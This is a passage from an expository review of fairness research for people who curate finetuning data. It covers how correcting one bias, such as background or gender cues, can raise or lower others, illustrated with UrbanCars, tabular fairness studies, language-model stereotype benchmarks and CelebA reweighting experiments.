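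The argument against guessing is stronger when the guess could lead to someone losing a job or their freedom. *FairLens* (Khazaie, 2026) tested eight models that answer questions about images, using scenarios from hiring, law and healthcare. The main failure was inferring qualifications, threat or illness from a face, rather than treating groups unequally. The weakest model did this on 99% of the questions that could not be answered from its input. Comparing groups will not reveal this problem if a model makes such inferences equally often for every group. A curator could add photographs with questions whose correct answer is that the photograph does not show enough to tell.

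### What the captioning study could measure

Wang and colleagues applied the taxonomy to a captioning system in 2022, using the 17,360 photographs mentioned earlier and 14,560 images from the web. They looked for words in the system's captions that neither the human labels nor the human captions supported, since such words might come from a stereotype. At least one such word appeared in 65% of the captions for the photographs and 79% of those for the web images. They treat these figures as upper bounds, because many of the apparent errors came from incomplete human labels.

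After the researchers controlled for size and position, the chance that a caption mentioned an object depended on the person's labelled gender for 23 types of object and on skin tone for 20. They had started with the 500 most common types. If they tested all of these at the 95% level, chance alone could produce about 25 differences, so the counts are weak evidence. Individual results, such as the one for ties, are more informative. The system also omitted people with darker skin slightly more often than people with lighter skin, but the 1.1 percentage point gap was within the margin of error.

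The counts of demeaning words were very uncertain. The best estimate for the web images was 28 captions, but the number could be anywhere from 7 to 613, depending on which meaning of each word one assumes. Known insults appeared in 178 human captions for the photographs and 27 of the system's, although each photograph had five human captions and only one from the system. Wang and colleagues think the system used fewer demeaning words because its captions were less varied. If so, finetuning it on more varied human captions might make its descriptions less generic but also teach it more insults.

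Some of the study's assumptions didn't hold. The software treated "pop" as a word for father and wrongly flagged a caption for leaving out a person who wasn't in the image. One human caption referred to whoever had posted the picture, and an abstract painting had no single correct description. Annotators labelled gender and skin tone by appearance, and Wang and colleagues accept that this may have mislabelled or erased some people. This creates a dilemma for curators, because they can't check whether captions neglect people with darker skin unless someone first labels people by skin tone.

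### Recognising relevant differences

Similar disagreements arise with text. Most fairness tests for language models reward identical treatment, so changing "Black" to "white" in a question should not change the answer. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Angelina Wang and co-authors reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks and found that 32 took this approach. They argue that fairness sometimes requires a model to distinguish between groups.

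Their own benchmark, the 16,000 questions described earlier, has eight equal sets. Four are descriptive, with answers that depend on facts such as American law or the make-up of an occupation. The other four are normative, with answers that depend on values. One normative question is who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party, a Lakota tribal member or a white American.

Wang and colleagues use two scores. Difference awareness is how often the model picks the correct group when a question calls for a distinction. Contextual awareness measures whether the model draws distinctions only where it should. It is the number of correct distinctions divided by the total of correct and unwarranted ones, where an unwarranted distinction is one drawn when groups should be treated the same. Each set has 1,000 questions that call for a distinction and 1,000 that do not. A model that draws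 600 correct distinctions and 200 unwarranted ones scores 0.6 for difference awareness and 600/800, or 0.75, for contextual awareness. Random guessing scores one third on both.

Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o, the two fairest by older tests, scored at least 0.95 on those tests but rarely more than 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models did better on contextual awareness but not on difference awareness, so the researchers doubt that greater capability alone will solve the problem.

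The newer results in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* show that a low score for difference awareness can have opposite causes. On questions about stereotypes, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna picked the correct group only 17% of the time, but it answered nearly all the equal-treatment questions correctly, as one would expect from a model that treats everyone the same by default. Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, had a similar score of 16% for difference awareness, but its overall accuracy implies that it got none of the equal-treatment questions right, so it was constantly distinguishing between groups, usually wrongly.

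Rewording the instructions can move a model from one fault to the other. This table gives GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy on questions about whether a racial group needs extra support to enter an occupation. The last column is calculated from the reported overall accuracy.

| Instruction | Correct when a group needs support | Correct when neither does |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 44% |
| Be unbiased and avoid stereotypes | 5% | 100% |
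| First decide whether group membership matters | 90% | 14% |
| As above, but the researchers supply the correct first decision | 92% | 80% |

When the model had to classify the questions itself, it marked group membership as relevant in 97% of them, although it was relevant in only half. It did well on both kinds of question only when the researchers classified them for it. This model can therefore meet both aims if someone can identify which questions call for which treatment.

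### The case for treating groups identically

Anyone can check for identical treatment by changing the group and comparing the answers. Identical treatment also guards against arbitrary discrimination, and the table shows that a model told to look for differences easily finds too many. Wang and colleagues accept that treating groups differently in the wrong situation is unfair and makes group differences look more rigid than they are.

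Some of their normative answers are also disputable. In one question, a joke that Africans take out loans to buy food counts as more harmful than the same joke about Europeans. A person who considers both equally harmful would lose marks without getting any fact wrong. The defence is that content moderators have to rank harms to decide which posts to deal with first. Wang and colleagues advise users to choose the sets whose values they share and not to average the scores.

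Group statistics are also a poor guide to individuals. *FACT-OR-FAIR* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses two kinds of question. A model should know which group has the highest recorded crime rate, but it should show no preference when a security guard asks which of four people is least likely to have shoplifted. The paper proves that accuracy and diversity conflict when both are measured on the same answers. With two options, a model that is right 90% of the time can score at most 0.47 for diversity on a scale from 0 to 1, and a model that is always right scores 0. But a model that can distinguish the two kinds of question can be accurate about statistics and neutral about individuals.

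There is some evidence that ignoring group membership makes a model more biased. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after alignment, the training meant to make a model follow human values. Its agreement with explicitly racist associations fell from 50% to 8%. But when it had to match the words "black" and "white" with other words, it linked "black" with guilt, weapons or negative traits 91% of the time, up from 64%. In the smaller 8B version, making the model represent these words as races reduced such links from 97% to 71%.

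But the words can refer to colours as well as people. When Sun and colleagues used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the aligned 70B model made the biased link 38.5% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. Part of the effect may therefore concern colours rather than people.

The benchmark is sensitive to wording, at least for small models. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) reports results for Llama 3.2 3B with 22 combinations of prompts. On the questions about harmful phrases, the model's score for difference awareness ranged from 0.015 to 0.444. A curator who compared two finetuned models of this size with a single prompt could easily pick the wrong one.

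### Teaching the distinction with finetuning data

Curators can include training examples that teach a model when to recognise group differences. In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) finetuned small models on 4,800 questions from the benchmark, although its creators intended it for evaluation only. The models were trained to classify whether each question required recognising a group difference and to generate an explanation. Before training, Llama 3 8B answered only 11% of the questions that called for equal treatment correctly, partly because about a quarter of its outputs contained no usable answer. Training raised this to 73%, while accuracy on questions that required recognising a difference stayed at about 65%.

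However, the explanations became more harmful. Asked whether a Catholic diocese may favour Catholics when it hires a director of religious education, the original model wrongly but harmlessly replied that only qualifications should count. After the first round of training, the model correctly said that religion was relevant, but added that Catholics have a superior moral understanding. An audit found that the explanations for 435 of the 1,624 test questions were more harmful than the original model's.

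Pan and colleagues tried to prevent this by giving stricter safety instructions to the larger model that wrote the training explanations. Harmful cases fell to 182, but accuracy on the equal-treatment questions also fell, from 72% to 60%. They got better results by training for accuracy first and then adding safer explanations for the cases that had gone wrong, which reduced the 435 cases to 119 with no loss of accuracy. But the researchers counted the harm on the same test questions the safer explanations had been written for, so the improvement would probably be smaller on new questions.

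## Experiments that correct one bias and measure the others

Pan and colleagues would have missed that their training made a model's explanations more harmful if they hadn't checked. Most studies of bias correction measure only the bias they target, so they can't show whether another bias has grown. A few experiments have also measured other biases, which grew in some cases and shrank along with the targeted bias in others.

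### Two shortcuts in photographs of cars

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, tested image classifiers on UrbanCars, a dataset they built. The model classifies each car as urban, such as a sedan, or country, such as a truck. The researchers pasted each car onto a background, such as an alley or a forest road, and put a second object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Misclassifying a car harms nobody, but using artificial images let the researchers set the strength of each spurious correlation exactly.

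In the training images, 95% of the cars of each type have a matching background and 95% have a matching object. The two matches are independent, so their shares multiply:

| Background | Object | Share of training images |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the car | Matches the car | 90.25% |
| Misleads | Matches the car | 4.75% |
| Matches the car | Misleads | 4.75% |
| Misleads | Misleads | 0.25% |

The test set contains all four combinations in equal numbers. A model that has learned to rely on the car should do equally well on each.

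Li and colleagues start from the model's accuracy on the mix of images found in the training set. They then calculate three gaps, the changes in accuracy when only the background is misleading, when only the object is, and when both are. Researchers more often report worst-group accuracy, but the worst group here is usually the one in which both cues are misleading, so that figure alone doesn't show which cue the model is using.

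After ordinary training, the model was about 97.6% accurate on the usual mix. Its accuracy fell by 15.3 points when the background was misleading, 11.2 points when the object was, and 69.2 points when both were. Accuracy in the last case was 28.4%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

The researchers then tried methods that use labels for the background, the object or both. This table shows two of them. Group DRO concentrates training on whichever group the model is doing worst on, and subsampling discards images until all groups are the same size.

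| Method | Cue labels used | Accuracy on usual mix | Background gap | Object gap | Gap when both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO | Background | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO | Both | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Subsampling | Background | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
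| Subsampling | Object | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Subsampling | Both | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |

Correcting one cue made the model rely more on the other in every case. This would not be visible from worst-group accuracy. When group DRO used background labels, accuracy on the worst group, the images where both cues are misleading, rose from 28.4% to 39.5%, but the object gap more than doubled.

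Subsampling shows most clearly how the model switched from one shortcut to another. After the researchers balanced the backgrounds, the model was right about 94% of the time when only the background was misleading. When the object was misleading, it was right about 56% of the time, whether or not the background matched. The model had stopped using the background and now depended on the object, even though balancing the backgrounds had not strengthened the link between object and car, which was still 95%.

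In the résumé example, balancing the sexes made the data itself less balanced by age. But in UrbanCars, the data stayed the same on the second cue and only the model's use of it changed, so a curator who inspected the dataset would not have noticed a problem.

Using labels for both cues solved most of this problem, but subsampling lowered accuracy on the usual mix to 71.1%, because it has to shrink every group to the size of the smallest, which leaves 1% of the training images. With the same labels, another method, domain-independent training, reached 89.0% accuracy with no gap larger than 2.2 points.

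### Correcting shortcuts without labels

Few real datasets have labels for every shortcut, so some methods try to infer the labels. One approach stops training early and uses the partly trained model's behaviour to infer which images contain a shortcut. This fails on UrbanCars because the model learns the two shortcuts, background and object, at different times. After one pass through the training data, its predictions agreed with the background 82.6% of the time and with the object 60.6%. After the second pass, both figures were about 71%.

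The number of passes therefore determines which bias gets worse, so a developer who treats it as a technical detail would choose between the two biases without knowing it. With one pass, a method called EIIL reduced the background gap to 4.2 points but increased the object gap to 24.7. With two passes, the background gap was 21.5 points and the object gap was 6.8.

General-purpose methods gave mixed results. CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, reduced the object gap to 4.8 points but increased the background gap to 45. Mixup, which blends whole images, slightly reduced both gaps. Li and colleagues count some very small changes as harmful. For example, they class one method as worsening the background gap because the gap rose from 15.3 to 16.0 points, although the method almost eliminated the object gap.

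Their own remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, requires knowing what the shortcuts are but not which images contain them. For UrbanCars, they made extra training images by swapping backgrounds and objects between the two types of car. They then trained a separate final layer of the model for each kind of altered image and another for the originals. A classifier estimates which kind of alteration a new image most resembles and gives the matching layer more weight. The model kept an accuracy of 96.7%, with gaps of 2.1 and 2.7 points for the single cues and 5.9 points for both.

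The layers are separate because a change that hides one shortcut can make another more prominent. Li and colleagues found an example in ImageNet, a standard photograph collection. Many of its training images of cartons have a Chinese watermark, and models learn to associate the watermark with cartons. When the researchers added a similar watermark to every test image, one standard model's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. Repainting training images in different artistic styles, a common way to stop models relying on texture, leaves the watermark visible or even makes it stand out.

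But the measured harm from this repainting was small. Adding the watermark to test images of cartons raised accuracy on them by 30 points after ordinary training and 36 points after training with repainted images. ImageNet has only 50 test images of each kind, so the six-point difference amounts to three images. The evidence for the remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, is stronger. It cut the loss of accuracy caused by the watermark from 25.4 points to 6.2 and reduced reliance on texture and background, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary images.

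Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer (2024) object in *ExMap* that developers often won't know the shortcuts in advance. Their method makes a heatmap of the pixels that influenced each prediction, groups similar heatmaps, and uses those groups in place of human labels. On versions of UrbanCars with only one shortcut, its worst-group accuracy came within 8 percentage points of the same training method with real labels. They report that it also helps on the original dataset, which has both shortcuts. The method is useful when nobody has labelled the data, but someone still has to check that the groups it finds correspond to the biases that matter.

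UrbanCars is close to a worst case because each shortcut is right 95% of the time and a second is always available when the first stops working. A weaker correlation would make the model less likely to switch shortcuts. The experiment still shows that harmful spillover can happen even when two biases are unrelated in the data.

### Sex, race and age in tabular data

Chen and colleagues looked for the same effect in predictions about people. They used five datasets, one each on income, reoffending and credit card default and two on healthcare use, all with two sensitive attributes. They corrected for one attribute at a time with each of 11 methods, and measured fairness on the other using selection rates, true positive rates and an average of both error rates. With four types of model, this gave 120 scenarios per method, each averaged over 20 runs.

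The average result, a loss of fairness in 57.5% of scenarios, is hard to interpret alone. A method with no real effect on the second attribute would still reduce its fairness slightly about half the time by chance. The share of scenarios with a large and statistically significant loss is more informative, and it varied enormously:

| Method | What it changes | Other attribute became less fair | Large, significant loss |
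|---|---|---|---|
| Fair-SMOTE | Adds synthetic training examples | 88.3% | 63.3% |
| Reject option classification | Reverses some uncertain decisions | 85.0% | 68.3% |
| Meta fair classifier | Changes the training objective | 81.7% | 69.2% |
| Reweighting | Changes the weight of training examples | 49.2% | 2.5% |
| Equalized odds processing | Changes some final decisions | 22.5% | 3.3% |
| Average of all 11 | | 57.5% | 29.1% |

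Two of the methods rebalance the training data. One, adding synthetic examples, had the highest rate of harm of any method, while the other, reweighting, did little systematic damage. Curators can therefore rebalance data for one attribute without necessarily causing harmful spillover to others.

Correcting a bias with reject option classification can hurt people who are disadvantaged in only one respect. Suppose a model favours men and white people, and a developer corrects it for sex. Where the model's predictions are uncertain, the method gives women the good outcome and men the bad one. White women and non-white men are likely to be among the uncertain cases, because each group has one advantage and one disadvantage. White women therefore gain and non-white men lose, which widens the racial gap.

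Chen and colleagues explain the results for Fair-SMOTE differently, saying that balancing the data for one attribute can make them less balanced for another, as in the résumé example. That may be only part of the explanation, since the two attributes were barely related in any of the five datasets. The three most harmful methods also reduced accuracy by 5% to 7%, compared with less than 2% for the others, while identifying a larger share of each outcome on average. One would expect this if the models had started to predict the rarer outcome more often. That change alone can widen the gaps between groups. If a model selects 10% of one group and 5% of another, doubling both rates also doubles the gap, from 5 to 10 percentage points.

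### When the same people are disadvantaged twice

Chen and colleagues also tested whether spillover depends on how much the groups disadvantaged on each attribute overlap. If mostly the same people are disadvantaged by sex and by race, helping them on one attribute should help on the other, but if they are mostly different people, helping one group is more likely to harm the other.

Fairness on the other attribute tended to fall in more scenarios when disadvantage overlapped less, with a correlation of −0.64 across the ten combinations of dataset and targeted attribute. It fell in about 80% of scenarios in the credit card data, where the overlap was lowest, and in 37% in the reoffending data, where disadvantage overlapped slightly.

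This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from only five datasets, and all of their overlaps were close to zero (between −0.07 and 0.10 on a scale from −1 to 1). The two healthcare datasets had almost identical overlaps, yet fairness fell in 69% of scenarios for one and 50% for the other, so other features of the data must matter too.

The 100 shortlisted résumés are a much more extreme case than any Chen and colleagues tested. Most of the men are older and most of the women are younger, so the overlap is −0.5 if we count men and younger people as the advantaged groups. If the pattern Chen and colleagues found continues this far, an employer with data like this should be especially wary of correcting for sex alone.

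### The cost of correcting two attributes together

Chen and colleagues instead applied each method to both attributes at once, because a second correction can undo the first. They judged the results by the largest gap between any two groups defined by a combination of the two attributes.

Reweighting reduced this largest gap in 90% of scenarios. MAAT and FairMask, two methods designed for several attributes, reduced it in 98.3% and 93.3%. Reject option classification reduced it in only 6.7%, so treating both attributes at once isn't enough to make a method work.

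Correcting the second attribute raised the average accuracy loss only slightly, from 2.1% to 2.4%, but roughly doubled the loss in F1-score, from 0.8% to 1.7%. F1-score combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds. Chen and colleagues average it over both outcomes, so mistakes on the rarer one count for more than in plain accuracy. In their income data, for example, 76.1% of people earn $50,000 or less, so a model that predicted this for everyone would be 76.1% accurate but would identify no high earners.

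Most of the doubling comes from Prejudice Remover, which adds a penalty for bias during training. Its loss in F1-score rose from 3.4% to 10.4% when it was applied to two attributes instead of one. The average loss for the other ten methods rose only from about 0.6% to 0.9%. Reweighting changed the F1-score by no more than 0.3% in either case. The extra loss from treating two attributes therefore depends heavily on the method and can be close to zero.

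These results are encouraging for the employer, but the datasets have between 7,000 and 49,000 records, far more than 100, and the experiments cover only sex, race and age. The models were also trained directly on tables of personal data, whereas a finetuned model may already have learned associations between these attributes during pretraining. Balancing a small dataset might not remove those associations.

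### Stereotypes in language models

In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2026) tested spillover in ten language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They used four techniques to reduce stereotypes about gender, race, religion or professions, and measured all four kinds of stereotype after each of the 160 interventions.

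Two of the techniques find a direction in the model's internal representations that separates, for example, "He is" from "She is", then remove it from one layer or from the last five. A third tells the model in the prompt to avoid bias. The fourth, BiasEdit, changes a small part of the model.

The test, StereoSet, gives a model a sentence and three possible continuations. After a sentence about a Hispanic neighbour, for example, one continuation states that he doesn't speak English, another that he is a teacher who went to college, and the third is an irrelevant remark about dogs. The stereotype score, S, is the percentage of cases in which the model finds the stereotype more likely than its opposite, so 50 is ideal. The language score, L, is the percentage in which it finds at least one of the meaningful continuations more likely than the irrelevant one. The combined score is:

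L × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

The combined score improved significantly for the targeted stereotype in 33 of 160 cases (20.6%) and worsened significantly for untargeted stereotypes in 151 of 480 (31.5%). Chand and colleagues conclude that harmful side effects were more common than success.

These figures don't show that one bias was exchanged for another, because the combined score also falls when a model becomes less coherent. Suppose a model has a language score of 90 and a stereotype score of 60, for a combined score of 72. An intervention that reduces the stereotype score to 55 halves the bias, but if it also reduces the language score to 75, the combined score falls to 67.5.

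The averages suggest that this kind of damage was common. Interventions against stereotypes about professions lowered the combined score for professions by 3.16 points. Interventions against racial stereotypes lowered it by 1.70 points for race and 3.20 for professions. Language scores fell in seven of the ten models, and smaller models generally lost more. The researchers removed the bias direction completely to expose side effects, so a gentler intervention might do less harm.

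The results differ when only stereotype scores are considered. The success rates of the four techniques imply that 78 of the 160 interventions reduced the stereotype they targeted. In 35 of those 78, a little under half, stereotyping elsewhere rose, which is about what one would expect if the other biases moved up or down at random. Developers still need to check for such increases, but the results don't suggest that reducing one stereotype usually makes others worse.

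The largest changes are also the least reliable. When the researchers targeted race, the stereotype score for religion rose by about 23% in one case and fell by about 13% in another. The religion test has only 78 items, so one changed answer moves the score by 1.3 points. Chand and colleagues suggest that religion may be closely linked to race and gender in the models, but they acknowledge that the small number of test items could also explain the changes.

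The study is good evidence that interventions on small language models can have side effects, and a good reason to measure them. It is much weaker evidence of what would happen if a curator added or reweighted examples, because none of the four techniques involves choosing a finetuning dataset.

### Corrections that reduced several biases

Other experiments have found that correcting one bias reduces others. Chand and colleagues say that their results contradict *Towards Transfer Unlearning* (2024), which suggested that spillover is usually beneficial. One reason they give is that their largest increase in stereotyping was nearly double the largest decrease, but the unreliable religion results weaken this argument.

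Cheng, Ge and Liu (2022), in *Toward Understanding Bias Correlations for Mitigation in NLP*, studied classifiers that flag toxic comments. Such classifiers often treat a mention of a group as a sign of abuse. In their dataset of about 404,000 comments, annotators had labelled 31.4% of the comments that mention Black people as toxic, compared with 11.4% overall. The researchers trained models to keep the error rates for different groups close to the overall rates, for one attribute at a time. The table shows how far error rates still differed, with lower numbers meaning less bias:

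| Attribute corrected | Gender bias | Racial bias | Religious bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.36 | 65.98 | 41.16 |
| Gender | 5.53 | 47.79 | 26.54 |
| Race | 7.78 | 39.58 | 34.95 |
| Religion | 11.26 | 66.53 | 26.41 |

Correcting for gender reduced religious bias almost as much as correcting for religion did. But when the correction was for religion, gender and racial bias rose slightly. These increases may be noise, since they are small and each figure is an average of only five runs. The large reductions are less likely to be noise. The corrected models were also more accurate, at over 89% compared with 85% for the original, so some of the reduction in bias may have come from better classification in general.

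Cheng and colleagues also corrected all three attributes together. The total for this model was 30.65, far below any total in the table, but they calculated it differently, comparing each group only with others of the same kind, such as Muslims with Christians and Jews, instead of with all comments. By this measure, correcting all three attributes beat correcting any two, which gave totals from 32.79 to 37.40. It remains unclear how much better it was than correcting gender alone.

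The same researchers found that corrections for different biases can interfere with each other in word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. They removed the components associated with gender, race or religion, then measured how far words for a group were from stereotyped words, with a higher score meaning less bias. Correcting for race alone raised the racial score from 0.892 to 0.925. When they corrected for gender first and then race, the score was still 0.892, so the second correction had achieved nothing. Correcting for both at once raised it to 0.924. But correcting for religion as well brought the racial score to 0.880, a change that was not statistically significant, so correcting more biases at once is not always better.

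In *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated groups of prompts that differ only in a demographic term, such as "young woman" and "young man", and finetuned language models to make the same predictions for every prompt in a group. They did this for gender and race only, and tested three English and two French models on nine kinds of bias.

The test, CrowS-Pairs, again has an ideal score of 50. Of the 35 scores for the seven untargeted kinds of bias, 26 moved closer to 50 and nine moved further away. The average distance from 50 fell from 12.0 points to 9.7. For example, one English model's score for religion fell from 71.4 to 43.8. But a French model's score for disability rose from 62.1 to 77.3, and an English model's score for sexual orientation rose from 47.6, which is almost unbiased, to 65.5.

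Seven of ten scores for the targeted biases moved closer to 50, and the untargeted biases improved about as often. The training may therefore have made the models less sensitive to demographic terms in general. That would explain why the untargeted biases improved, but it could also make a model ignore differences it should recognise. Lan and colleagues accept that some associations are harmless, such as Christians being more likely than others to be in a church, and that their method doesn't distinguish these from prejudice.

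### What separates harmful from helpful spillover

The clearest difference is whether the biases are alternative cues or effects of the same fault. In UrbanCars, the model can guess the type of car from either the background or the object, so preventing it from using one can make it rely more on the other. A toxicity classifier that reacts too strongly to any mention of a social group has one fault that appears as several biases. Many comments also mention more than one group, so correcting how the model treats comments about women can change how it treats comments about Black women. This explanation fits both results, but no experiment has tested it by varying how the biases are related while keeping the method the same.

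It also doesn't explain why the toxicity results were so lopsided. Gender corrections don't seem to have spread further just because more comments mention gender. Correcting for race helped with the other biases and correcting for religion did not, even though only 10% of the comments mention one of the two races and about 17% mention one of the three religions.

The correction method matters at least as much as which biases are involved. On the same tabular datasets, one way of rebalancing the training examples caused a large loss of fairness on the other attribute in 63.3% of scenarios, while another did so in 2.5%. Methods that sharply change how often a model predicts each outcome, or that damage its language ability, can worsen many measures at once. If several scores get worse, a curator should therefore check for these problems before concluding that the objectives conflict.

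The employer's safest assumption is that sex and age might behave like the cues in UrbanCars. If being a man and being younger both predict who was shortlisted in the past, a model that can no longer use sex may rely more on age. Counting résumés won't reveal this, so the employer would need a separate test set to compare the model's errors before and after the correction in each of the four groups by sex and age. The set would need enough suitable and unsuitable people in every group, including older women.

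## Experiments that change the make-up of the finetuning data

The employer's simplest correction is to change which résumés the dataset contains, or how much each one counts, without changing the training method. Experiments with photographs suggest that this can remove most of one bias with little loss of accuracy. Experiments with text have been less successful, and researchers have seldom tried to correct two kinds of bias in the same dataset.

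### Weakening a correlation with gender

Wang and Russakovsky tested an eye-bag classifier on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Their test set has equal numbers of men and women, but women make up 20% of the people with eye bags. The researchers finetuned pretrained models on 1,024 photographs and varied the correlation level between gender and eye bags in those photographs from 0% to 100%, while keeping the test set the same.

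The measure of bias was the false positive rate for women minus the rate for men. The measure of performance was AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random photograph with eye bags than to a random one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The most accurate of the pretrained models, MoCo, was also the most biased. When the finetuning dataset had the same correlation level as the test set, the model wrongly reported eye bags 46 percentage points more often for men than for women. The researchers then raised women's share of the eye-bag photographs in two ways, by bringing in new photographs and by reweighting the ones they already had:

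| Women's share of eye-bag photographs | AUC, new photographs | Gap, new photographs | AUC, reweighting | Gap, reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | −0.46 | 0.892 | −0.45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 | 0.886 | −0.34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.86 | −0.17 |

With new photographs, raising the share of women among people with eye bags from 20% to 30% cut the gap by about two fifths and left AUC at 0.88. Raising it to 40% almost closed the gap but lowered AUC to 0.85. Some loss is expected because gender helps predict eye bags in these test photographs, and the corrected model relies on it less.

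Reweighting requires no new data, but at a correlation level of 40% it removed only 62% of the gap, compared with 89% for new photographs. This is probably because reweighting adds no variety. To get from 20% to 40%, each woman with eye bags counts double and each man counts three quarters as much, but the model still learns from the same women. The employer would have this problem in a severe form, since it has only four older women in its data and giving them more weight adds no new examples.

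Eye bags are four times as common among men as among women in the test set, so Chouldechova's identity implies that equal error rates would make the model's positive predictions less reliable for women. The experiment measured AUC and the false positive gap, neither of which would show this difference.

They repeated the experiment on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, with 5,000 finetuning images. For detecting chairs, a model pretrained to recognise places had a higher AUC than MoCo (0.84 compared with 0.81) but a larger gap (−0.024 compared with −0.015). Raising the correlation level from 20% to 40% kept the places model's AUC at 0.84 and reduced its gap to −0.002, so a developer would not have to choose the less accurate MoCo to get a smaller gap. However, the gap was already small, and on COCO it did not shrink steadily as the correlation weakened. One good result among 11 versions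 of the dataset is weaker evidence than a steady trend, because some versions will do well by chance.

### Adding an underrepresented appearance

Wang and Russakovsky studied underrepresentation in separate experiments. They combined two appearances into one category, such as blond and brown hair into "light hair", and pretrained one model on each appearance. They then finetuned both models on 128 photographs in which the two appearances were equally common among the positive examples. A model's AUC on the appearance missing from its pretraining data was 0.124 lower than that of the model pretrained on that appearance. The difference was 0.036 when the models were finetuned on 1,024 photographs.

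A more realistic finetuning dataset would contain few examples of the neglected appearance, so the researchers next started with a share of 10%. With 128 photographs, raising the share to 30% made up for the missing pretraining in six of 12 pairs of appearances, and with 1,024 it did so in eight.

In one experiment, researchers finetuned models to recognise 15 kinds of household object using 128 photographs, 90% from COCO and 10% from Dollar Street. Most COCO photographs come from richer regions, while Dollar Street shows homes around the world at many levels of income. An answer counted as correct if the right object was among the model's top five guesses. On Dollar Street photographs, a model pretrained on ImageNet was right 8.4% of the time, and one pretrained on GeoDE, which was deliberately collected from many parts of the world, was right 13.1% of the time. Raising Dollar Street's share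 of the finetuning data to 20% brought the ImageNet model to 21.7%.

Replacing about 13 photographs in the finetuning dataset therefore helped more than switching to a model pretrained on more diverse data. But the improved model still missed nearly four objects in five. Here and in the hair experiments, the researchers measured success only on the neglected kind of image, so the results don't show whether the models got worse at recognising the common kind.

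Wang and Russakovsky never corrected both biases in the same dataset, so their experiments can't show whether the two corrections interfere with each other. They could easily do so. For example, if the new photographs of soap from poorer countries mostly showed women, adding them would strengthen the correlation between soap and gender.

### When bias from pretraining persists

The amount of correction a finetuning dataset needs depends partly on what the model learned in pretraining. Wang and Russakovsky pretrained one model to distinguish men from women, which made it highly sensitive to gender, and three others on hats, fringes and chubbiness. After finetuning on 1,024 photographs, the gender model was more biased than the others for four of 11 facial attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eye bags) and no more biased for the other seven.

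Bias from pretraining was more likely to persist when an attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the finetuning data, which rewards the model for continuing to use gender. It was also more likely to persist when the attribute was hard to see compared with gender, such as eye bags rather than glasses. The estimates for both effects are statistically significant but imprecise, since they come from only 22 observations.

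The third was a small finetuning dataset. The gender model needed about 512 photographs to become as fair as the comparison model for earrings, and about 4,096 for eye bags. A model with no pretraining was fairer than either, but much less accurate when data were scarce. But on a version of COCO in which objects strongly predicted gender, going from 1,000 to 10,000 photographs increased the difference between the models. The researchers suspect the model kept benefiting from the correlation because it was so strong.

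How much of the model the developer finetunes also matters. Wang and Russakovsky adjusted every layer and describe their results as an upper bound on what finetuning can do. They think this difference explains why an earlier study by Salman and co-authors, which froze some layers, found that bias could persist even when the finetuning data did not contain it.

Freezing layers may also explain a surprising result about pretrained models that a vendor has already made fairer. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, trained more than 10,000 models to distinguish water birds from land birds, treating the background (water or land) as the sensitive attribute. They trained base models with a penalty for unfairness, then finetuned only the final layer with a separate one. They varied the strength of both penalties and used three fairness criteria: equal selection rates, equal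 false positive rates, and equality of both true and false positive rates.

A plot for each base model showed the accuracy and unfairness of all its finetuned versions. The best versions form a Pareto frontier, along which improving one measure means worsening the other. The stronger the fairness penalty on the base model, the worse this frontier became, so developers had to accept less accuracy, more unfairness or both. The fairness criterion used for the base model affected the frontier more than the one used in finetuning, and using the same criterion for both had no consistent advantage.

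Hopkins and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why this could happen. They represent finetuning as choosing new weights for features that the base model has fixed. A developer can undo the base model's fairness on one attribute only by using large weights, but fairness on a second attribute requires small ones. A vendor's correction for sex could therefore make it harder for the employer to correct for age. The bird experiments do not test this, because they have only one sensitive attribute. They also impose fairness through penalties rather than through the choice of data. An employer who finetuned every layer could change the features, which the argument treats as fixed.

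### Balancing representation and association together

In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to correct two kinds of bias in CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions, by changing its training data. Representation bias means that a group is too common or too rare in the data. Association bias means that a label such as "pilot" is more common for one group than for others. A dataset can have either without the other. If 80% of the people in it are men, but the same proportion of men and women are pilots, it has only representation bias.

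Their algorithm, Multi-Modal Moment Matching or M4, gives every example a weight q. Let S be 1 if the example belongs to a group and 0 if not, let Y be 1 if it carries a label and 0 if not, and let π be the share of the data that the curator wants the group to have. M4 looks for weights that bring two averages close to zero:

Representation: average of q × (S − π)

Association: average of q × (S − π) × Y

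If the first average is zero, the group's weighted share of the whole dataset is π. If the second is zero, the group's share of the examples with the label is also π. Its share of the examples without the label must then be π too, so the label no longer helps predict who is in the group.

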